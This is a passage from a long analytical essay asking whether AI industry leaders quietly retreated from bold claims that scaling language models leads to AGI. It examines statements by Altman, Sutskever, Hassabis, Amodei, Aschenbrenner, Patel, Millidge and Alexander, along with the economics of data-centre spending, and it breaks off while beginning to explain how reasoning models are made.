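In Sam Altman's formula, a model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of the resources behind it, chiefly training compute, data and the computing power used to run it. Every tenfold increase in resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $10 billion to $100 billion adds as much as going from $1 billion to $10 billion. Altman wrote that one could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get "continuous and predictable gains", and that the scaling laws behind this were accurate over many orders of magnitude.

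The published laws are about loss. Taking logarithms of the law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted for computing power gives:

−log L = 0.05 × log C − 0.05 × log C₀

Few people use "intelligence" to mean the negative logarithm of the loss, but Altman's formula would follow only from a definition like that, and even then perhaps only for training compute. In published data, the link from loss to test scores is unreliable, and the link from test scores to general intelligence is even weaker. Altman used the predictability of loss, which researchers can measure, to support a claim about intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Of his statements on record, this one comes closest to the inference Shackel calls "Motte, therefore Bailey".

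He didn't draw that conclusion, though. He wrote only that systems which "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and he made his forecasts conditional on the observations continuing to hold. He also lengthened the list of resources without pointing out the change. In September 2024 he wrote that deep learning improves with "compute and data", and five months later he added the computing power used to run models. The long record of accurate prediction is mostly for training compute and data.

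Altman's definition of AGI also changed. In February he called it "a weakly defined term" and said he generally meant a system that can handle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Handling problems in many fields is an easier standard to meet than doing most economically valuable work. Applying the February definition to the January claim would make that claim considerably weaker, but Altman had said in January that he meant AGI in the traditional sense.

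By June 2025 Altman was even more confident. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" and that the insights behind GPT-4 and o3, one of the new reasoning models, "will take us very far". He still expected further discoveries, perhaps including better algorithms, and thought AI would help make them. At Cambridge he had treated a new idea as something developers had to find before they could reach the goal, but he now wrote as if new ideas would come along the way.

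### The term AGI goes out of favour and comes back

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. That summer Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super-useful term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, called this a striking retreat for a company built on "AGI hype". Marcus, in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, wrote that Altman had been "retrenching like mad". Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Goldman that Altman was trying to avoid regulation. Tegmark thought it smarter for companies to "talk about AGI in private with their investors", but the article gives no example of this.

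Altman had already called AGI a weakly defined term in a February post, before the disappointment over GPT-5 and a month after announcing that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He also had a contractual reason to be careful with the term. Goldman explains that Microsoft would lose some of its access to future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. In a footnote to the February post, Altman said he wasn't trying to alter the definitions in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

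Altman soon went back to using the term "AGI". In February 2026, he told the audience at TreeHacks, a student programming contest at Stanford, that current sophomores would "graduate into a world with AGI in it", according to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026). In May he wrote that OpenAI should increase its efforts on "personal AGI", according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’*. When the company released GPT-6 Astra in September, it announced the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported.

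A critic could point out that Altman spoke boldly about AGI, played the term down when a product disappointed, and then spoke boldly again. This resembles a motte-and-bailey more than anything else he did. But he fell back on the claim that the term isn't useful, which is different from claiming that larger models keep improving. He then returned to the claim that AGI is close, which leaves open how anyone will build it. The sequence therefore supports a complaint about shifting standards for AGI better than a complaint about scaling.

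### The bet on another architecture

Marcus's best-known report of a concession is about the same TreeHacks appearance. Altman was apparently asked which neglected area of research resembled OpenAI in its early days. He said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and predicted that it would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs, the older sequence-processing networks that transformers largely replaced. He also suggested that AI models were now clever enough to help find it.

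In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus presented this as an admission that AGI requires such an architecture. He noted that Altman didn't claim to have found one, and called the remark "a significant retrenchment" from Altman's January 2025 claim. He slightly misquoted that claim as "we now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood", leaving out the word "confident".

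More importantly, Altman could bet that a better architecture exists without conceding that one is needed. An airline executive who expects a much better engine within ten years hasn't admitted that today's aeroplanes can't cross the Atlantic. Altman told the same audience that sophomores would graduate into a world with AGI, so he probably thought the current approach would achieve AGI and a new architecture would then improve on it. He could also have meant that AI would find the architecture within two years and that AGI would depend on it. The quoted words allow this reading, but Marcus needed evidence for it before writing "concedes".

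Marcus's underlying complaint is fair. If OpenAI knew how to build AGI in January 2025, it is reasonable to ask fourteen months later how much progress it has made and which parts of its plan have worked. Altman's talk of another discovery as big as the transformer doesn't answer that.

Two months after TreeHacks, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger statement than any of Altman's. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked him why the company had closed its video generator to concentrate on the GPT models. Brockman mentioned the debate over how far text models can go and said that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question" and that "it is going to go to AGI."

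Brockman was explaining company strategy in his official role, so it is fair to hold OpenAI to this statement. It is close to the bold claim, though he meant the whole "core reasoning GPT series", which also handles speech and images and uses more than pretraining. He still expected to "do the further science and research". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on this line, Brockman said "absolutely, yes", because a company in this field has to make a bet. That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim that the question has been definitively answered.

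Later in the spring or in the summer, Altman returned to Stanford and responded to critics such as LeCun, who calls language models a dead end. "Betting against LLMs scaling at this point feels quite misguided to me," he said, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He thought a generation of researchers had been too sure of what scaling couldn't do. He said language models can produce new knowledge, and cited an OpenAI model that had disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture, presumably the unit distance problem in geometry that Financial Express described. He also said that on very long tasks requiring good judgement, language models "seem much worse than people".

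In 2023 Altman doubted that cloning human text could lead to discoveries in physics. By 2026 he was citing a mathematical discovery as proof that the sceptics were wrong about language models. Both statements can be right, because the newer model was trained to do more than imitate text. Still, a candid advocate would have told the Stanford audience that he had once shared some of LeCun's doubts.

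### The four conditions applied to Altman

The weakest part of the charge is its first step, which is to show that laboratory leaders made the bold claim. Altman seems never to have said that enlarging existing language models is enough, and when students asked him whether it was, he said no. His essay *The Intelligence Age* leaves readers with something like the bold claim, and Brockman came closer to stating it, but both men left room for further problems and research.

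The evidence of a retreat is thin too. Marcus told Altman's company and the rest of the field in 2022 that scaling wouldn't reach AGI, and by Marcus's account, Altman responded by calling him a "mediocre deep learning skeptic". That insult doesn't replace a bold claim with a safer one. Altman's reply to LeCun at Stanford is a better candidate. LeCun's complaint is that larger language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and saying that scaling still brings improvements doesn't answer it. But Altman also offered a discovery that bears directly on the complaint and volunteered a serious weakness, neither of which is typical of someone retreating to a more modest claim.

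Altman did not return to a claim about scale afterwards either. OpenAI's "AGI era" describes a product and gives little indication of what produced it. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman, at an Amazon conference that December, predicted that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The forecast is extravagant, but Altman offers no theory behind it, just as Musk offered none for his deadline.

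The Cambridge answer is the strongest evidence against the charge. The more natural reading is that Altman changed his mind once, between late 2023 and early 2025, as reasoning models arrived, though he can be criticised for never explaining the change. A critic could use the same answer to argue that he alternated, cautious with students and bold with readers of his blog. That would require him to have gone back to saying a breakthrough was needed after announcing in January 2025 that OpenAI knew the method, and the TreeHacks remark shows this only if one accepts Marcus's reading of it.

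### How fast the industry changed its account

Others besides Altman also shifted their emphasis. In December 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that industry figures had abruptly changed their account of scaling. If the two are right, outsiders have reason to discount the industry's next confident account, since the same people were equally confident about the last one.

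Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a version of the newer account in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog on 23 December. Clark said that reports of scaling "hitting a wall" were true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less than their predecessors had on difficult benchmarks. He thought the reports were false in a larger sense, because techniques like those behind o3 meant that scaling was continuing, although one now had to count the computing power spent after training as well as during it.

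Three months earlier, Altman had written that deep learning got predictably better with scale, and he did not mention a slowdown. OpenAI's reasoning models partly explain this quick change, since they were new and people had to revise their views to account for them. But the revision also deserves some suspicion, because it let companies keep asking for computers after the original reason for buying them had weakened.

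This change of account is still a poor basis for a motte-and-bailey charge. Clark stated what had gone wrong and what he was now counting, so anyone could see that the account had changed. He and Altman also worked for competing companies, so the September essay and the December remark don't show one speaker retreating.

### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever was a better representative of the scaling view than Altman. He helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the power of large networks and large datasets. His argument that good prediction requires understanding also provides much of the support the bold claim needs. According to Goldman, Sutskever led colleagues in campfire chants of "Feel the AGI!" while he was OpenAI's chief scientist.

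Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Sutskever in November 2025 as calling 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Now that the scale was so big, he said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He also complained that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" (quoted in *The Post-Transformer Era*) because everyone started to do the same thing, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas.

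Some readers concluded that he expected progress to stop. Within days he posted a clarification on X, saying that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that something important would still be missing. He thus kept the modest claim that scaling helps while rejecting the bold claim that it is enough.

This looks like open revision. Sutskever put dates on the era of scaling, which he had done much to bring about, and said publicly that it was over. But he didn't say that he had been wrong to expect more from scale, and a listener could conclude that scaling had been the right strategy until 2025. That may be what he believes. He also had an interest in the new message, since he had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that could hardly outspend its largest rivals and would benefit if ideas mattered more than computers. His statement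 is still a revision despite that interest, and he hasn't since gone back to promising AGI from scale.

### Hassabis and the remaining big ideas

Marcus wrote in a March 2026 post that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was "no longer on board" with pure scaling, and listed him with Sutskever and LeCun. The three have very different histories. LeCun was already talking about diminishing returns in 2023, so his view isn't a recent change. "No longer" implies that Hassabis once supported pure scaling, but Marcus doesn't quote him saying that he did.

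The earlier evidence suggests the opposite. In 2020 Gwern wrote that DeepMind held only the weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithms. This frustrated Gwern, who had no motive to understate the company's commitment to scaling.

Hassabis said much the same about the future in 2026. Transformer reported that he told a podcast existing techniques might "just scale up" to AGI "with some innovation", and that he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" were still missing at about 50 per cent. This is a middle claim, because it leaves at most about a 50 per cent chance that no big idea is needed. That chance includes cases that need "some innovation", so his probability for the bold claim must be lower. In 2022 Alexander gave a similar estimate, a 40 per cent chance that no further paradigm shift would be needed.

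Hassabis's position has been fairly stable, but his 50 per cent estimate that something major is missing is safe whichever way things turn out. He can point to the missing ideas if the next models fall short, or to the other 50 per cent if they succeed. The estimate would be more informative if he said which ideas he had in mind and what a model could not do without them. Goldman also quotes him telling reporters that the world was "on the cusp" of AGI, and people who heard only that would probably not have guessed that he gave even odds to something major being missing.

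### What the spending on data centres needs

Critics often treat AI spending as proof that companies believe the bold claim. Fortune reported in March 2025 that predictions of AGI "help justify" the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy, and that most academics in the field seemed to share LeCun's doubts about reaching AGI with larger language models. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* argues that the industry earmarked trillions for data centres with the stated aim of building AGI and is now backing away from that promise.

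Altman's case for investment in *Three Observations* doesn't mention AGI. Suppose, as his first observation implies, that each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence. If each unit multiplies the economic value of AI by ten, value keeps pace with cost. If each unit multiplies it only by three, a project costing ten times as much is worth three times as much, and investors should eventually stop. Altman claims that the value of increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that the multiple keeps rising. Once the multiple passes ten, each new project returns more per dollar than the one before. He concludes that there is no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

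The whole argument depends on that third observation, for which he gives no figures. One reason to believe it is that a system that can do an entire job may well be worth far more than one that speeds up parts of it. But that reason brings something like AGI back into the argument. Without such a system, there is little reason to expect the value of better models to keep accelerating.

His second observation, that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, makes the problem harder. A company that sold only today's abilities would need to sell ten times as much next year to earn the same revenue. So it has to find many new uses or keep improving its models, and the modest claim is that it can keep improving them.

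How much of the bold claim must be true for an investment to pay off therefore depends on how much the company spends. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres that last five years, it must earn $20 billion a year after running costs to get its money back. Businesses that want better coding tools and office assistants might provide that, so the modest claim and healthy sales would be enough. If the company spends $2 trillion, it must earn $400 billion a year. It is hard to see where that would come from unless AI could do a large share of the work that people are now paid for, which is close to OpenAI's definition of AGI. Even then, the investor doesn't need AGI to come from scale alone.

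OpenAI's leaders have made both speculative and commercial arguments for building more computing capacity. In September 2025 Altman proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and he speculated that with ten gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer. In the same post he called increasing compute "the literal key to increasing revenue". Brockman told Kantrowitz that customer demand had left OpenAI short of computing power, and that the company couldn't fully supply even its two most important applications. Such demand would justify building a lot of capacity even if language models never reach AGI.

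According to leaked documents mentioned by Gizmodo, OpenAI and Microsoft once defined AGI as a system able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. An executive who promises AGI in that sense is forecasting profits, but an investor is likely to imagine something much grander. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said he doesn't expect even the version in the companies' contract to be achieved "anytime soon". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, so at least one major backer seems to think the investment can make sense without it.

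## The reply that the view always included new ideas

Advocates of scaling have an answer to critics who say that the industry changed its account. The answer is that the account stayed the same and the critics had heard only half of it. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. The leading advocates never claimed that enlarging language models would be enough by itself.
2. They claimed that scale is the main driver of progress, provided that the data, the training goal and the network's design are suitable.
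3. The methods that came later, such as training models to reason by trial and error, are suitable methods of this kind.
4. Those methods therefore fulfil the original view, and an advocate who points to them isn't retreating.

If the premises are true, a motte-and-bailey charge fails at its first condition, because these advocates never asserted the bold claim. But anyone can say afterwards that they expected it, so the premises need support from texts written before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Gwern's description of GPT as one part of an AGI and de Freitas's list of unsolved problems both predate o1. Dario Amodei's view matters more than either of theirs, because he now runs Anthropic and says he has held the same hypothesis since 2017.

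### The "big blob of compute"

Amodei wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" for his colleagues while he was a researcher at OpenAI. For years outsiders knew the document only from his descriptions. In 2026 the journalist Kevin Roose posted the first ten of its more than 25 pages in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. Roose held back the rest because it is dense and consists mainly of Amodei arguing with AI safety researchers. Amodei didn't want to comment.

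Amodei argued that creating any given intelligent behaviour is "mostly about providing a large, minimally structured mass of computational capacity". A rich environment and a training process then shape that mass to suit the task. He compared this to making snowflakes. Nobody can build one from bits of ice with tweezers, but snowflakes will form in a big enough chamber with enough raw material and the right temperature, pressure and humidity.

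He later listed the ingredients from memory in two interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also interviewed Sutton. The interviews were *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (August 2023) and *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). Both times he said there were seven, though in 2023 he couldn't remember the last one.

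| Ingredient | Snowflake passage | 2023 interview | 2026 interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Raw material | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Size of the chamber | Yes | Not listed |
| Quantity of data | Quantity of experience | Yes | Yes |
| Quality of data | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, with breadth |
| Training goal | Laws of physics | Yes, including reinforcement learning | Yes, including reinforcement learning |
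| Length of training | Waiting long enough | Not listed | Yes |
| Suitable network structure | "Shape" | Yes, as "symmetries" | Not listed |
| Numerical stability | Normalization | Yes | Yes |

The lists differ a little, as one would expect from memory, but all of them include the training goal. In 2023, a year before o1, Amodei gave next-word prediction and reinforcement learning as examples of a goal, and said a goal that doesn't reward the right thing gets you nothing. A LessWrong commentator, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, didn't think Amodei's claim that his view hadn't changed was a "retcon", a rewriting of the past to fit the present. The passages Roose published support that judgment.

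It is unclear when Amodei wrote the document. Roose puts it in 2017, before GPT-1. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that he wrote it just after GPT-1 came out, which would mean mid-2018. In 2023 he couldn't remember whether he wrote it before or after the transformer paper, from June 2017. The date hardly matters for reasoning models, which came years later in any case. It matters more for the transformer, because if Amodei had already seen it when he wrote the hypothesis, he can't be credited with leaving room for it in advance.

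Amodei also said in 2026 that the document wasn't about language models in particular. When it was written, OpenAI was training systems to control robots and to play the video game Dota, and he thought the same few ingredients mattered in all of them. So the bold claim misstates his view. His claim was broader, since it covered any intelligent behaviour, but the word "mostly" made it weaker.

### How little he expected from new ideas

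In the 2023 interview, Patel asked whether the label "scaling" hid the importance of an invention like the transformer. He assumed that Amodei had been thinking of LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, when he wrote the document, and scaling those up would not have produced Claude 2.

Amodei answered with the ingredient he called symmetries, meaning that a network's structure has to suit its material. An image-recognition network, for example, should treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The structure of LSTMs prevents them from looking back over the whole of a long text, so some of the computing power used on them is wasted. The transformer removed that limit. Patel suggested that on this view a better algorithm removes an artificial hindrance rather than making the blob more powerful. Amodei said that was "a little how I think about it".

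Amodei allows for new ideas but gives them a small role. When Patel asked whether another invention as big as the transformer was coming, Amodei said it was possible, but that progress was already so fast that such an invention would only speed it up, "probably not by that much". He also said that the things models couldn't do didn't seem different in kind from the things they could. According to his February 2026 summary of the hypothesis, cleverness, techniques and the feeling that "we need a new method to do something" don't matter very much.

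Amodei's view always included ingredients besides size, but most of them, including reinforcement learning, were already familiar when he wrote the document. An advocate who defends him by saying that his view always included new ideas is therefore describing it badly. He also expected that developers could manage without another big discovery, which puts him nearer to the bold claim than the reply suggests. But in 2023 he said there was "no guarantee" that next-word prediction would keep supplying everything else developers need.

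He had once expected smaller gains from increasing model size than he later saw. He told Patel that when he first looked at GPT-3 in 2020, he thought it had captured the essence of language, and he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than making the model larger. He had considered spending as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Pretraining then kept producing gains, which surprised him. Although this is a recollection, it doesn't flatter him, and he offered it before reasoning models existed.

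In the 2026 interview, Patel raised an objection that he loosely attributed to Sutton. Companies now build special practice environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser, but something that could really learn as people do wouldn't need them, so the companies may be scaling the wrong thing. Amodei replied that the purpose of these environments was breadth. GPT-1 had trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, whereas GPT-2 trained on a wide sample of the web and began to generalise. He expected the same from a wide range of practice tasks. He conceded that models need trillions of words and people don't, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He had said much the same in 2023. If it turns out that nobody can reach AGI without first discovering how people learn from so little, he will have been wrong, and he couldn't easily claim that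 his list of ingredients had allowed for that discovery.

In public, Amodei often leaves the ingredients out. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, he told the Financial Times that he saw nothing slowing down and that the "big blob of compute" had a long way to go. That name mentions only one of the seven ingredients, so newspaper readers could reasonably think that computing power is the whole theory.

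### Aschenbrenner counts ideas as computing power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most detailed version of the view in June 2024, three months before o1. In Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of a long online essay, he argued that AI systems able to do the work of an AI researcher were "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He divided past progress into three parts:

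- **Compute** is the physical computing power used in training. It had grown about threefold a year, and GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much as GPT-2.
- **Algorithmic efficiency** is the saving from better training methods. If a new method gets the same performance from a tenth of the computing power, he counted it as a tenfold increase in "effective compute". He credited such methods with a factor of 10 to 100 between GPT-2 and GPT-4.
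- **Unhobbling** means removing obvious handicaps that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His examples include training on human feedback, letting a model work through a problem step by step, and giving it tools such as a web browser.

Multiplying the gains from physical compute and better algorithms gives an increase of roughly 30,000 to 1,000,000 times in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by another factor of about 100,000 by the end of 2027, including a factor of about 100 from better algorithms. He also expected further "unhobbling", his term for changes that let models use more of their existing abilities. His forecast therefore included new ideas from the start, and it could fail if researchers stopped finding improvements, even if companies built every data centre he expected.

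He also described something close to a reasoning model in advance. A model in 2024 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he compared to a person thinking for a few minutes. Using millions of tokens would be like giving the person months. He suggested that "a small amount of RL" (reinforcement learning) might teach models to correct their errors and make plans. He estimated the gain from a result in the board game Hex, where about 16 times more computing power during play could replace a tenfold increase in training. At that rate, 10,000 times more thinking would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more training. Nobody knew whether the Hex result would hold for language models, and he presented this as an "if".

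Aschenbrenner rejected the bold claim, too. Developers were running out of internet text, and he wrote that "without something new here, this paradigm will (at least naively) run out". He saw a very real chance that progress would stall. In the same chapter, he announced that "we are on course for AGI by 2027" and advised readers to believe in straight lines on a graph. Readers who remember only that advice miss his caveats, though he put the advice first.

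His chapter therefore supports the reply's first and third premises well, but it fits less well with the second, that scale is the main driver. Aschenbrenner wrote that algorithmic progress, once unhobbling is included, was "maybe even a majority" of the gains. The second premise is consistent with this only if effective compute counts as scale. But he allowed that future algorithmic gains might include breakthroughs like the transformer, and his method would count even one of those as an amount of computing power. If every successful idea counts as scale, then scale is the main driver by definition, and the premise can't help anyone decide whether to spend more on chips or on researchers.

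### Patel's "LLMs++"

Six months before Aschenbrenner, Patel (2023) tried to weigh the whole dispute in *Will scaling work?*, most of which is a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic. They disagree about "LLMs++". Patel doesn't define the term, but programmers use "++" to mean "increase by one", and he evidently meant language models with improvements.

The Skeptic's main worry is data. A rough extrapolation suggests that a model able to write a scientific paper would need about 10^35 arithmetic operations in training. Patel had put GPT-4 at about 10^25 in his interview with Amodei, so the new model would need ten billion times as many. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so the data would have to grow by the square root of that, or 100,000 times. The Skeptic concludes that developers will be stuck unless models can somehow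 produce their own training data. He also says that nobody has shown reinforcement learning adding to a model's underlying abilities.

The Believer answers that reinforcement learning becomes practical once a model succeeds occasionally. If the model completes a long proof once in a hundred attempts, developers can reward that success, and the rate may climb to ten and then ninety in a hundred. Patel published this in December 2023, so people were already openly discussing the idea that reinforcement learning would take over where pretraining fell short. Even the Believer's case depends on expected improvements like this as well as on bigger computers.

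Speaking for himself, Patel wrote that "some amount of scaling can get us to transformative AI", because a model that reached the irreducible loss would be able to automate most cognitive labour. This is the bold claim, or very close to it, about what is possible in principle. The loss formulas don't support it, because they don't predict what a model at that loss could do. But Patel immediately added that many theoretically possible things have proved intractable, such as fusion power and flying cars.

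Patel's final estimate was a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware together would produce AGI by 2040. He gave a 30 per cent chance that the Skeptic was right and language models, "and anything even roughly in that vein", won't work. These two outcomes don't cover every case, since language models might produce AGI in 2045, or something quite different might produce it in 2035. Still, he set a date and said roughly how far the improvements could differ from language models before he would count himself wrong.

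### Whether such a view excludes anything

Critics can reply to all three men that if a view of scaling allows for any new idea that turns out to be needed, nothing could ever count against it. If a bigger model does better, the view's defenders can say that scale worked. If it needed a new design to do better, they can say that the design unblocked scaling, and if it does no better at all, they can say that something must still be blocking it.

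Amodei came close to reasoning this way in 2023, when Patel asked how he would explain a plateau. He said that developers might have run out of data or computing power, or might not have the right architecture. If they had tried every architecture and a much bigger model still wasn't any better, he would blame next-word prediction and turn to some kind of reinforcement learning. Each explanation attributes the plateau to a missing ingredient, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But he also said he would be "very surprised" by a plateau that had nothing to do with architecture, so he wasn't claiming to have foreseen every outcome.

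A qualified claim can do better if its author says beforehand what the qualifications are and what happens when one of them fails. Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, attempted this on his blog in August 2026. He wrote that scaling "is not an operation but a regime", which developers enter only when five conditions hold together:

1. The training objective rewards an ever closer match to the data and offers no shortcuts.
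2. The data contain an almost endless supply of patterns that are hard but possible to learn.
3. The architecture can represent those patterns and stays numerically stable as it grows.
4. The training procedure keeps reducing the loss without breaking down.
5. The hardware and software can run training at that size.

These conditions lead to predictions that a laboratory could test. If a model can learn its data perfectly, a larger one has nothing left to learn, so scaling should stop helping. If the training program has a small leak that reveals the token the model is supposed to predict, a small model may never find the leak, but a large one will exploit it and collapse. Training with the simplest optimisation methods should fail at large sizes even with excellent data. A model that kept improving when Millidge expects it to stop would count against his view.

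The most relevant prediction is that progress on new mathematical problems should become extremely slow for models trained on raw web text. A model learns its training text, which may not be what its developers want it to learn. While models are weak, getting better at web text also makes them better at mathematics, because the web contains some mathematics. As they improve, further gains on web text help less with mathematics, because a model has to absorb forum habits and celebrity gossip before it reaches the rare passages of advanced mathematics. This prediction conflicts with the bold claim in its simplest form, in which developers keep enlarging models on the same kind of text, and it comes from someone who thinks that scaling "definitely does work".

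Two weaknesses remain. Nobody seems able to check the second condition without training a model. Millidge says that large collections of natural text have roughly the right structure because of "largely unknown processes". If the main sign of the right structure is that scaling works, the condition is circular. He also worked most of it out after the fact, and admits that these points were not obvious beforehand. Advocates would have to say in advance whether the condition holds for new kinds of data.

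Millidge's history also counts against the reply's second premise. He writes that the kind of scaling Kaplan and Hoffmann studied has played "a relatively small part" in AI's progress, and that better-chosen data explain why small models now beat much larger ones from a few years ago. He adds that what companies claim to be scaling has shifted from parameters to computing power, then data, and then reasoning. An advocate may fairly say that scale made the other improvements worthwhile, but none of these writers provides enough evidence to show that it was the main driver.

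### Alexander's argument that new paradigms won't delay AGI

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander supposed that the sceptics were right and AGI did need a new paradigm. He asked how much difference that would make, rather than arguing that language models could absorb any missing ideas. He was arguing against people who conclude that AGI must be too distant to worry about.

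His first premise is that the idea still missing for AGI is probably about as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or at most as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010. He reasons that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. He adds that sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models and transformers.

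The second premise is Lindy's law, a rule of thumb which holds that something will probably go on for about as long as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer without an equally big invention, so one should expect to wait another nine. For something as big as deep learning, the wait is sixteen years. Alexander then gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting only three years for the first and five for the second. He doesn't show the calculation, but a standard form of the law reproduces his figures:

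P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

T is the number of years since the last such invention, and t is the further wait. The chance is one half when t equals T. For a 25 per cent chance that the invention has arrived, the chance of still waiting must be 75 per cent, which happens when t is a third of T. The same formula gives the other end of the range, which Alexander leaves out:

| Invention as big as | Years since the last | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
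|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

He concludes that even someone who thinks language models are a dead end should see a 25 per cent chance of the missing paradigm arriving within three to five years. Believers in language models expect AGI in about the same time. This is a good argument against the complacent view he is attacking, because a 25 per cent chance of something so dangerous is worth worrying about.

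He then makes the stronger claim that the best forecast is to extend the present trend, whether or not language models can follow it all the way. In the past, he says, new paradigms let scaling continue after an old one had stopped turning computing power into results efficiently. Language models still do so efficiently, so the laboratories have no reason to gamble on anything else. If progress with language models stalls, he says, there will be "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out existing proposals. One of these will work, and progress will continue from where it stopped and at the same rate.

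### Objections to the argument

Alexander answers two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries come first, so the next paradigm should take longer to find. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances about constant. He adds that AI research is growing unusually fast and may soon have help from AI. The second objection is that a new paradigm takes years to become useful, as the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT. He replies that developers spent most of those years scaling up, and that the computers now exist.

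Lindy's law is a weak guide when it rests on one interval. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Someone applying the law in 1970 would have expected the next landmark around 1973 and given only a 7 per cent chance to the forty-year wait that followed. In 1990 the same method would have given 2013, three years late. The landmarks since 2017 are much closer together, which may be because progress is faster or only because people remember recent steps in more detail.

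The law also predicts the next invention of a given size, but not whether it will be the one AGI requires. A discovery as big as the transformer might greatly improve robotics without supplying what language models lack, or AGI might require two such discoveries. Patel's Skeptic made a related point in 2023, arguing that to fix the shortage of data, a new architecture would have to improve on transformers by more than transformers had improved on LSTMs, a step that took over twenty years. This argument depends on reinforcement learning and synthetic data failing to make up for the shortage, which the Skeptic assumed for the sake of argument.

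The two halves of Alexander's argument are also hard to reconcile. If a wall appeared today, the formula behind his first set of figures would give only about a 5 per cent chance of a paradigm as big as the transformer within six months. Yet in the second half he expects a wall to cause a few months of confusion. He could reply that the right proposal already exists and that laboratories will notice it only when they need it. That is possible, but then the nine years since 2017 reflect how little anyone wanted a replacement, so he can't also use them to estimate how hard one is to find. He gives no example of a field that met a wall and got past it in months. The new paradigm might also not progress at the old rate, since Amodei told Patel in 2023 that LSTMs would have had a different slope from transformers.

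The argument still isn't a retreat. In 2022 Alexander gave only a 40 per cent chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift, so he already allowed for such a shift four years before this essay. He also says that he is accepting the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument. And he expects AGI on roughly the present schedule, which goes far beyond the modest claim and is hardly a safe position to fall back on.

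A company that had promised investors AGI from its own language models would be evading that promise if it made the same argument, because a rival might find the new paradigm. Alexander made no such promise, and his forecast can be tested. If the leading laboratories stall and are still stuck three years later, his forecast of a few months was wrong.

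## Whether reasoning training and test-time compute count as scaling

Alexander was writing about a new paradigm that AGI might still require. Some researchers think the field already went through one in late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Others see reasoning models as more scaling. Much of this disagreement is about the word, which has two senses:

- In the narrow sense, scaling means enlarging pretraining, with more parameters, more text and the computing power to process them.
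- In the wide sense, it means spending more computing power on any method that benefits from it. This includes reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

Suppose someone wrote in 2022 that scaling would lead to AGI, and in 2026 she points to reasoning models as evidence that she was right. She is defending the same claim if she meant "scaling" to include reasoning training and test-time compute, but otherwise she has replaced it with a different one.

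### How a reasoning model is made

Developers start with ordinary pretraining, which produces a base model. This model can continue any text but has not been trained specifically to solve problems.

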